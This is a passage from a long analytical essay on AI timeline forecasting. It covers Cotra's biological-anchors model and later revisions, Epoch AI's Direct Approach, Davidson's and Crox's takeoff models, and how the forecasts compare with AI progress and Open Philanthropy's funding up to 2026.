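### New inputs for Cotra's model

Marius Hobbhahn, later of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, revised Cotra's model in 2022. He assumed that better algorithms halve the compute required every 16 to 19 months. He also thought a transformative model could run at about a third of the brain's speed, rather than ten times its speed, as Cotra had assumed. His version gives a 10% chance that the compute is affordable by 2025, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2052.

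Hobbhahn said explicitly that these are dates when somebody *could* train TAI. He guessed that engineering the model, training it and seeing an economic effect would take up to four more years. After allowing for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, he put his own median at about 2041. He therefore thought 2036 was probably too early, whereas the upper-bound reading implies that TAI will probably arrive by then. By December 2023 he had changed his mind, and his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

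In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2036. Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the automated researchers would soon build AI that could do the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the work go ten times faster, it would take one year.

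The lower bar also reduces the compute requirement. Cotra still saw little evidence that a model could be trained with little compute to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she no longer thought this was necessary. AI research involves a lot of coding, which she thought a model could learn with short horizons. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough.

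In 2020, routes like this one, which need less compute, were a reason to think that her probabilities were too low. Including one in the forecast makes the median earlier but also less safe as an upper bound, because fewer omitted routes remain that could make TAI arrive sooner.

One of her other reasons was that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In the crude calculation, where the gap closes by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, correcting that error alone makes the date almost three years earlier. She also became modestly more confident than her original 80% that scaling up 2020 techniques would work, because deep learning had gone two more years without stalling.

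Chinchilla scaling moved Cotra the other way, toward a higher compute requirement. It showed that developers could get better results from the same compute by training smaller networks on more data. Cotra bases her network's size on the brain, so for her the finding meant training that network on more data. Her readers found this odd, and one objected that the old training method still worked as well as before and that discovering a better one could only bring TAI closer.

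The reader is right if the requirement is a ceiling, meaning the compute needed for a method that we already expect to work. But Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a brain-sized network properly, and that estimate can rise as we learn more about proper training. Another reader explained the difference by saying, roughly, that Chinchilla scaling makes the forecast later if you start from the brain's size and earlier if you start from a target loss.

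### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI ask how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a person's. They start from the model's loss, and call their method the Direct Approach because it uses measured scaling laws and no biology.

The argument depends on the idea that a model is competent if its work can't be distinguished from people's. If a model wrote worse research papers than scientists do, a judge could use the defects to identify it, so a model that nobody can identify must be at least as good as the people it copies. But a model can be as good as people without being indistinguishable from them. A program can be superb at Go, for example, and play nothing like a person. Copying people is therefore harder than matching their competence,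 so the compute needed to copy them is an upper bound on the compute needed to match their competence.

The calculation begins with a model's loss at predicting the next token. The part above the irreducible minimum, which we can call the excess, measures how far the model's text differs from human text. Barnett and Besiroglu use the scaling law behind Chinchilla scaling:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

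E is the irreducible part, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI sets A at 306, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 in its interactive version of the model. If a developer divides C FLOP between parameters and data in the best way, the last two terms add up to

excess ≈ 716 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

At 10^24 FLOP the excess is about 0.195.

Next, imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge stops when one answer reaches 90%, or odds of nine to one. On average this takes about 1.76 divided by the excess, or nine tokens for the 10^24 FLOP model. (The natural logarithm of nine is 2.2, and a judge who is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time moves 80% of that distance on average.)

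People need much more text than an ideal judge does, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's figure by a slowdown factor. Their colleagues at Epoch gave a median guess of 53 for this factor. With a factor of 50, a human expert needs about 450 tokens to detect the 10^24 FLOP model. Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's k-performance.

The last step is to choose a k-performance that would be transformative. Epoch used writing scientific papers as its example task, and its staff's guesses centre on about 21,000 tokens. To last 20,000 tokens against the human expert, a model has to last 400 against the ideal judge, so its excess must fall to 1.76/400, or 0.0044. Solving for C gives about 5 × 10^34 FLOP. This is close to Cotra's medium-horizon median, although the calculation doesn't use any estimate of the brain's computation.

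The answer is extremely sensitive to the two guesses. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* notes that halving the excess doubles the time a judge needs. With these constants, each halving takes about 90 times as much compute.

| Length of text | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 50 times slower | 250 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens, an average scientific paper | 5 × 10^35 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
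| 20,000 tokens | 2 × 10^39 FLOP | 5 × 10^34 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 × 10^43 FLOP | 2 × 10^39 FLOP | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |

Epoch's staff considered all three slowdown factors fairly plausible, so the method hasn't narrowed Cotra's range much. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that it could, because the slowdown is measurable. They suggest showing volunteers a text word by word and recording when each is 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggest checking the method on chess and Go by comparing its predictions with the compute that programs actually needed.

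### How the bound could fail

Barnett and Besiroglu call their distribution "technically" a soft upper bound, and they assume that the scaling law will hold over many more orders of magnitude. The constant E is one weak point. In the discussion of Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a reader pointed out that E is the lowest loss one architecture can reach with one kind of training, which may be higher than the true unpredictability of text. Barnett agreed and added that a limited context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) was a reason to expect E to be higher.

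The ceiling disappears if the architecture's limit is even slightly above the true figure. Suppose it is 0.01 above. Then the excess never falls below 0.01, so the human judge catches the model within about 8,800 tokens on average, and no amount of compute would raise that to 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss in their experiments at 1.9, so a difference of 0.01 would be an error of about half a percent. Yudkowsky's architecture objection therefore applies to the Direct Approach too, and nobody is likely to measure E precisely enough to rule it out.

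Data is a more immediate problem. The 5 × 10^34 FLOP run would train a model with about 2 × 10^15 parameters on 5 × 10^18 tokens. A reader of Cotra's update cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available, about 1.5 million times fewer. More parameters can't make up the difference because the term B/D^β depends only on data. With 3.2 trillion tokens, that term equals 0.13, so by this law the human judge would detect even an infinitely large network after about 700 tokens. Developers may find other kinds of data or learn to use text more efficiently, but then the ceiling depends on those discoveries as well as on compute.

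The human judge also weakens the argument, because a person might miss a defect that an ideal judge would find. In the example, replacing the human with an ideal judge raises the requirement from 5 × 10^34 to about 6 × 10^45 FLOP. That increase of eleven orders of magnitude comes from things people fail to notice, and some of those could matter. For example, a paper can read well and report an experiment that wouldn't work. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, but a better judge has a smaller slowdown factor, which raises the ceiling.

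Readers also doubted that writing papers amounts to doing science. One said that scientists buy expensive equipment because they have to test their ideas against the world, which nobody can do by reading text. Barnett agreed. He was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long passages, and he said it was questionable to assume that TAI would follow. So even if the compute ceiling is right, it may apply to a capability that falls short of TAI.

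### Turning the bound into a best guess

Barnett distinguished the upper bound from his best guess. In the comments on Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reader complained that the approach used upper-bound assumptions as an overall forecast. Barnett replied that his own distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, after a downward adjustment of a few orders of magnitude. Applying Epoch's 5/7 adjustment to the example's 5 × 10^34 FLOP gives about 9 × 10^31, nearly the same figure.

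Epoch AI thought its bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if models of this kind remain the dominant approach in AI. Epoch lowered the requirement before combining it with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms in an interactive model, which gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Because of that reduction, the median is not a latest likely date. It is also not exactly the forecasters' own best guess, since Epoch warned that the output was not its authors' all-things-considered view, and Barnett defends a 47% chance of TAI before 2043 in his essay.

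The model also gives a 9% chance that TAI won't arrive by 2100. Until January 2024, its graphs left this out because Epoch rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% within the century. Every simulation uses the same form of scaling law, so the 9% covers cases where the requirements aren't met by 2100, but not the possibility that improvement stops.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's figures for investment and algorithmic progress with those of the XPT forecasters. The model still implied TAI by 2070, but the same forecasters had put the chance of that below 20%. They presumably rejected the model's compute requirement or its assumption that enough compute leads to TAI.

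### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses Cotra's distribution over training requirements but changes how quickly developers reach them, by letting AI speed up research on better chips and algorithms. In his best-guess scenario, AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP, in 2020 terms, and all of them at 10^36. Between those points, it takes over more and more of the research.

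Suppose AI automates half the tasks in some field. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the field's output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this raises output. Davidson guesses it would add at most another factor of four, so the total gain would be between 2 and 8 times. In his simulations, automation shortens the time AI takes to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them by a factor of about 2.5.

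His median year for AGI is 2043, and he gives 2053 for Cotra's model. Some of the difference comes from a higher limit on spending and from running very large numbers of AI systems, but none of it comes from the training requirement. Someone who had treated 2053 as a latest likely date could accept Davidson's result without changing her mind. Someone who had treated it as a best guess would have to decide whether she believed in the feedback loop. (John Crox later reran the model with newer data and got 2030.)

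Davidson openly assumes what Yudkowsky disputed, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. He says that AGI comes from improving and scaling current methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". The framework therefore leaves out the chance that current methods stall or that a new paradigm arrives first. It also leaves out data shortages and the time it takes to deploy a finished system.

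He didn't treat the results as a bound. He used his own judgment to adjust the simulation's estimate of the time between AI being able to do a fifth of tasks and all of them, allowing for delays and sudden jumps in ability. His median was still about three years, but his 80th percentile was 10 years, compared with 7.6 in the simulation.

One of Barnett's readers combined the two approaches by entering requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP into Davidson's model, which gave dates of 2029 and 2044. Doubling the returns to software research changed the dates to 2027 and 2033. A strong feedback loop makes the date less sensitive to the compute requirement, so a loose upper bound on compute can still give a fairly tight upper bound on the date. But the bound on the date then also depends on how well AI can do AI research, which biological anchors don't measure.

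### Models from 2025 and 2026

Epoch went further in this direction with *GATE* (2025), which joins a compute-based model of AI development to a model of automation and economic growth. Epoch offers it for simulating a wide range of scenarios. Epoch's *Impact report 2025* says the model still needs calibrating against real data before it produces realistic predictions. Its median settings give AGI in 2034, but that date is neither a bound nor a best guess. The model allows for uncertainty about how much of the economy AI can ever automate, so users can explore scenarios in which AI falls short of full automation.

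The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, does give best guesses. Its model still calculates effective compute, but it uses the performance of existing systems to estimate how much is needed. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model extrapolated time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

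*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) therefore adds two measures, the leading developer's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simplified version of the uplift calculation uses Kokotajlo's estimates that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

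The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the full model's output. Kokotajlo hardly changes it, and was struck that all three measures gave him about the same date. His colleague Eli Lifland moves it later, because the model may contain unknown mistakes and data may be harder to get than it assumes. A third forecaster lowers the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The remaining 20% has to cover both ordinary delays and the possibility that the current approach fails.

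These dates are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If a slowdown is possible, a median of 2028 on that condition implies a later median for the real world. So the AI Futures Project presents a best guess, but leaves out a reason for delay that a latest likely date would need to account for.

The group has also become less comfortable with relying on training compute, which all these forecasts use. Its website now shows an index of AI capabilities by default instead of effective compute, partly because it seems "increasingly fraught" to assume that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

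## 2025–2026: What AI progress so far says about each reading

TAI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can score the predicted dates yet. But forecasters can check the inputs, and effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. That makes an early arrival more likely, but it doesn't automatically favour the soft upper bound reading, which rests on a particular reason for expecting TAI early.

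### Crox's check of the growth rates

In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox (2025) updated Davidson's model with newer data, mostly from Epoch AI. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's measurements implied about 12-fold, because each year developers were using at least four times as much physical computation and better algorithms were cutting the amount needed to about a third.

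Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold growth against an expected 3.6-fold. The 10.7 is close to Crox's figure, but the 3.6 is harder to explain, because Alexander also uses it for the measured growth in physical compute alone (3.6 times a threefold gain from algorithms is roughly 10.7). Crox's figure of 2.5 for what the original model expected is the safer comparison, because Cotra's long-run assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms also multiply to about 2.5.

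| Growth in effective compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to close a gap of ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Crox, for Davidson's original settings | 25 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander, for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 18 |
| 10.7 times | Alexander, from Epoch's data | 9.7 |
| 12 times | Crox, from Epoch's data | 9.3 |

Crox doesn't expect the fast rate to last for ten orders of magnitude. He thinks physical compute can keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres.

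Faster growth explains only part of his new date. He also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

| Settings in Davidson's interactive model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

People usually quote 2030 as Crox's result. That is the mean of three scenarios he worked out separately: an aggressive one ending in 2026, a central one in 2027 or 2028, and a conservative one in 2035.

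Crox calls the lower requirement the more debatable of the two changes. He estimates that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that the best of them had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take six more orders of magnitude. Starting from 2.5% instead, Crox gets a requirement of 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. The 2.5% is a judgement based on evidence such as a METR test in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours per task. Crox says the forecast would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%.

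Crox's requirement therefore isn't derived from the brain. If he is right, the old figure was about 5,000 times too high, which would support Yudkowsky's claim that the biological estimates were too high. But Crox still relies on Davidson's guess about the six orders of magnitude. When he raises that to eight in his conservative scenario, the requirement goes back up to 10^35.

### Why Cotra's algorithms improved too slowly

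Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very good. Her assumptions implied that a $1 billion training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that year, used 5 × 10^26. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, did far worse. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that in 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and didn't expect a $300 million run until 2050. Crox cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

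The big error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed about 44 times less. The trend across the six designs they measured was a halving every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

Cotra assumed slower progress than that. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors, and every two to three and a half years for the others. She gave two reasons in a passage that Alexander quotes. First, large groups of researchers can aim directly at a benchmark like AlexNet's, but nobody can measure progress towards a transformative model, so gains have to come from work on other tasks. Second, such a model might need separate improvements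 in vision, language and movement. She added that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input, and that many readers would want to change it.

Cotra's reasons for caution were sensible, but they explain less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4. The study's own rate reduces it by a factor of about 13, and the rate that Epoch measured for language models, threefold a year, reduces it by a factor of about 240.

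Most of it came from the choice of task. Alexander says later research found the apparent speed of progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings. A comparison at a fixed, low level of performance also misses methods that help mainly at large scale, such as the Transformer. But the threefold figure rests on limited data and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

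Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. We can check this with the crude calculation that gave 2045 for the medium-horizon anchor, but the result depends on an assumption he doesn't discuss, Cotra's limit on how far algorithms could improve. For that anchor, she allowed a total gain of three orders of magnitude over 2020 methods.

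| Assumptions | Medium-horizon anchor affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | About 2045 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, up to her limit | About 2043 |
| The same, without a limit | About 2032 |
| No limit, and all effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025 | About 2030 |

Assuming faster algorithmic progress hardly changes the forecast date if Cotra's limit on total improvement stays the same, because algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that limit of three orders of magnitude by 2026. Moving the date from the 2040s to the early 2030s also requires assuming that algorithms can improve much further than Cotra allowed. That may well be true, but we can't establish it from five years of measured progress.

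### Early for a different reason

Suppose TAI arrives in 2031. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by then, and she treated such figures as rough central estimates of the chance of TAI. The arrival would count against that reading but not refute it. Someone who took the 10% as a minimum and put the chance at 30% would have given the outcome three times the probability, so the arrival would be moderate evidence for their view. It would be much weaker evidence for the bare claim that TAI will come by about 2050, because that claim fits an arrival in 2049 just as well.

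The cause of an early arrival matters too. According to the bounding argument, TAI would probably arrive before the forecast date because somebody would find a route that needed less computation than a giant neural network. But the forecasts have moved earlier mainly because developers are advancing along the giant-network route faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. In the notation used for Kokotajlo's and Karnofsky's argument, the chance that developers can complete the brute-force route by a given year, s, has gone up. We have learned little about r, the chance that another route produces TAI first.

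So the median was probably too late, but the bounding argument does little to explain why. If investors had lost interest in 2021, the same argument would have produced a latest likely date that was too early. The argument depends on a forecast of affordable compute and gives no reason to expect that forecast to err in one particular direction.

The two explanations overlap somewhat, since a 240-fold saving in compute over five years is, in one sense, a series of routes that need less compute. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's figure would be too high because researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and they found them faster than she assumed. But her model was supposed to include such improvements, and she and Epoch AI based their argument for an upper bound on routes outside the model. Hobbhahn's 2022 revision, which simply assumed faster algorithmic progress, looks better on this point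 than either side's argument about bounds.

Shah agrees that Cotra's timelines were too long, but he thinks the main reason is that she left out how AI would speed up AI research before TAI arrived, an effect that Davidson's model later added. Alexander replied in effect that this feedback had barely begun by February 2026, so it couldn't explain why progress had already been faster than forecast. The feedback also plays a small role in Crox's central scenario, where it brings full automation forward by only one or two years.

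### Did plain scaling level off?

Yudkowsky had guessed that the exact GPT design, even at brain size, would behave like GPT-4 and not much better. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he again guessed that scaling GPT alone would not produce AGI.

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test. OpenAI built it mostly by training a larger model on more text, without the extra training in step-by-step reasoning that its other new models were getting. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives an estimate of over 10^26 FLOP for its training, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. It was better than GPT-4, but smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason beat it at mathematics.

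This fits Yudkowsky's description of how such a model would behave. His prediction that the training error would level off has been less accurate. Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held, over a range that now reaches about a thousand times GPT-3's compute. A model can keep getting slightly better at predicting text without becoming much more useful, which may be what happened here.

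It is still a weak test, because GPT-4.5 used only about five times as much computation as GPT-4, and even a tenfold increase can be too small to show whether a design is levelling off. The median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which assumes the least computation for training a brain-sized network, is 10^31 FLOP, about 100,000 times more than GPT-4.5 used. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4.5's design, so nobody outside the company can say how closely it follows GPT-3's. Developers will probably never run the full test, since they have found better uses for the money.

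Besides plain scaling, many later systems use mixture-of-experts, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a possible advance. Developers also give later systems far more reinforcement learning and let them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* quotes an estimate that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier version of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

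| Addition | Part of the exact GPT design of 2021? | Part of Cotra's broader route? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Yes, as ordinary algorithmic progress |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | No | Yes, since her longer horizons describe training with delayed feedback |
| Long reasoning at run time | No | Partly, since she suggested chaining short pieces of reasoning but counted only training compute |

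The success of these systems therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrow prediction. If anything, developers' need for the additions supports it. But a soft upper bound always relied on the broader premise that something fairly close to known methods would work with enough computation and some years of experiment. All three additions took researchers only a few years, and all still involve training large neural networks by gradient descent. That should raise anyone's estimate of w, the chance that the brute-force route works, though not to certainty until TAI exists.

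Run-time reasoning is the hardest to classify. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* calls it "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky meant, because it sped up progress and changed how ability depends on training compute, the relationship that Cotra relied on. Alexander also sees a bend in the trend around 2024, when these methods appeared, but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm or to matter much over a dozen orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply put the gain at about two years of progress at almost no cost, but thought such gains couldn't continue for long because very long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring people.

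Alexander seems right about the size of the effect, since two years of progress is small compared with a dozen orders of magnitude. But his critic seems right about what kind of effect it is. Somebody who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5, so a forecast based on one total for the training run now leaves out some of what makes models better.

### The largest runs against the anchors

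To compare a recent training run with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert its compute into 2020 terms, and the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows this conversion for Grok 4, allowing for five years of progress.

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Anchor medians it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two and a half years | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | None |
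| Threefold a year | 10^29 FLOP | Lifetime |
| Tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for recent progress | 5 × 10^31 FLOP | Lifetime and short horizon |

Physical compute has kept growing since then. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the largest training runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, they now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Matching them with 2020 algorithms would take about 6 × 10^30 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year, which is still below the short-horizon median. If it has improved tenfold a year, the figure is about 10^34 FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's whole distribution.

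The last figure is hard to use as evidence that TAI is imminent. If effective compute has almost reached Cotra's median, her model implies a nearly 50% chance that the requirement has already been met, yet there is no TAI. Developers may need a few more years to assemble data and experiment, as her definition allows. Or the requirement may lie in the upper half of her distribution, or tenfold progress since 2020 may be too high an estimate. With threefold progress, most of her distribution still lies ahead, and we can learn very little from the absence of TAI.

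Physical limits could also slow the growth of training compute. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP, data at 10^30 and communication inside data centres at 10^31. If compute stopped growing at 10^29 FLOP, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 300,000 to reach the medium-horizon median, far more than Cotra's limit of 1,000 on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, they would reach that factor in about 2031.

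Alexander uses METR's time horizons to judge which anchor was right. In February 2026 AI systems could complete tasks that take people hours, and were close to completing tasks that take a day. Since TAI hadn't arrived, he rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon concerns how soon feedback arrives in training. Models trained mostly to predict the next token, where feedback is immediate, can now do tasks that take people hours, which looks more like evidence that training with short horizons can teach models to do long tasks.

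Alexander also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, sits near the average. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* answers with a deliberately absurd example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but allows a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. The two extremes cancel, but a minister would still be right to distrust the 2.5%. The comparison is unfair to the lifetime anchor, which recent training runs have at least made easy to test, but it is a good reason not to treat cancellation as a sign of accuracy.

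### Work, growth and the remaining doubts

Current models do a lot of skilled work but don't yet replace the people who do it. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and choose their own output over better work by people.

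Epoch is one small research institute, so its tasks may not be typical. Still, these weaknesses concern judgement over a long project, which Cotra expected to take a lot of compute to train.

World economic growth is far below Cotra's threshold for TAI, a tenfold speed-up that would take it from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Even a correction ten times as large would leave US growth far below 20%.

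Growth figures lag behind AI progress, however, because businesses take time to adopt new tools. Cotra defines TAI by the effect software would have if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Low growth in 2026 shows that TAI has not yet had that effect, but it is weaker evidence about how soon somebody will build TAI.

Forecasts now cluster around much earlier dates than Cotra's. Alexander says opinions range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. A participant in the December 2025 discussion gave about a 55% chance that by 2037 AI would be able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He thought Yudkowsky's implied forecast would look better than Cotra's if this happened before 2037 and worse if it happened later, so he considered the dispute almost a coin toss.

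In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Such doubts directly affect the choice of w, and Crox's corrections make little difference to anyone who sets w low.

The survey is less decisive than it sounds. Three quarters of respondents calling something unlikely doesn't mean it has a 25% chance, and someone can doubt scaling while expecting new ideas to arrive soon. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as scaling. Researchers who would have excluded reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning could say that events since 2024 have proved them right, because developers had to add something beyond scaling, while those who would have included these methods have more reason to reconsider.

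### How Open Philanthropy used the median

In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's view of timelines had centred on Cotra's median of thirty years, that leaders who disagreed mostly expected AGI even later, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had power over money or publicity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He said in advance that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 was no defence, comparing it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would go down within a week.

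Shah, whose research group Open Philanthropy had once funded, partly agreed with the accusation. He said that if one had to assign the organisation a belief in about 2020, it would be a median of roughly thirty years until transformative AI. But he didn't think it had set out to promote that number, and he recalled a staff member refusing to tell him their opinion so that grantees wouldn't adopt it. Of the organisation's published reports, only Cotra's gave about thirty years. Another gave a much later date, and Davidson's gave a much earlier one.

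Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who worked on the report's model said its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. The timing therefore may not mean that Open Philanthropy waited until short timelines were respectable. Cotra had also moved her own published median to 2040 in August 2022, though Yudkowsky probably wouldn't count this, since he had said that posts by individual staff would not change his mind.

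He pointed instead to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered money for arguments that might change its views on AI. He said all the prizes went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation. They took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep that confidential because they feared drawing others into building AI. If such secrecy was common, Open Philanthropy's public statements would have made its timelines look longer than they were.

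In the strongest reply, one commenter said that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had been aimed at cases where AI came in less than thirty years, because people could do more about those. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that a chance above 10% of AGI by 2036 was important to how highly he ranked the problem.

A funder can focus on early TAI even if its median forecast is late. Suppose there is a 20% chance of TAI by 2036, roughly Cotra's figure, and a grant does ten times as much good if TAI comes that early. The early cases then contribute 2 units of expected value (0.2 × 10) and the later ones contribute 0.8 (0.8 × 1), so a funder whose best guess is 2050 should still plan mainly for the years before 2036. We therefore can't infer from its grants whether it read the median as a best guess or a latest likely date.

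Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, because he thought that when researchers hear a funder call AGI distant but worth some precautions, they will write papers to suit that view, whatever the funder's reasoning, and that such papers do net harm. Others in the discussion said this poorly described the staff they had known.

The record mostly supports him on the narrower question. Cotra called her figures a rough central estimate, Karnofsky's probability for 2060 was lower than her model's, and Shah recalled a median of about thirty years. If Open Philanthropy had treated 2050 as a latest likely date, its best guess should have been noticeably earlier. Karnofsky described the anchors as a way of bounding timelines, but he used the bound mainly to argue with people who thought TAI was far off.
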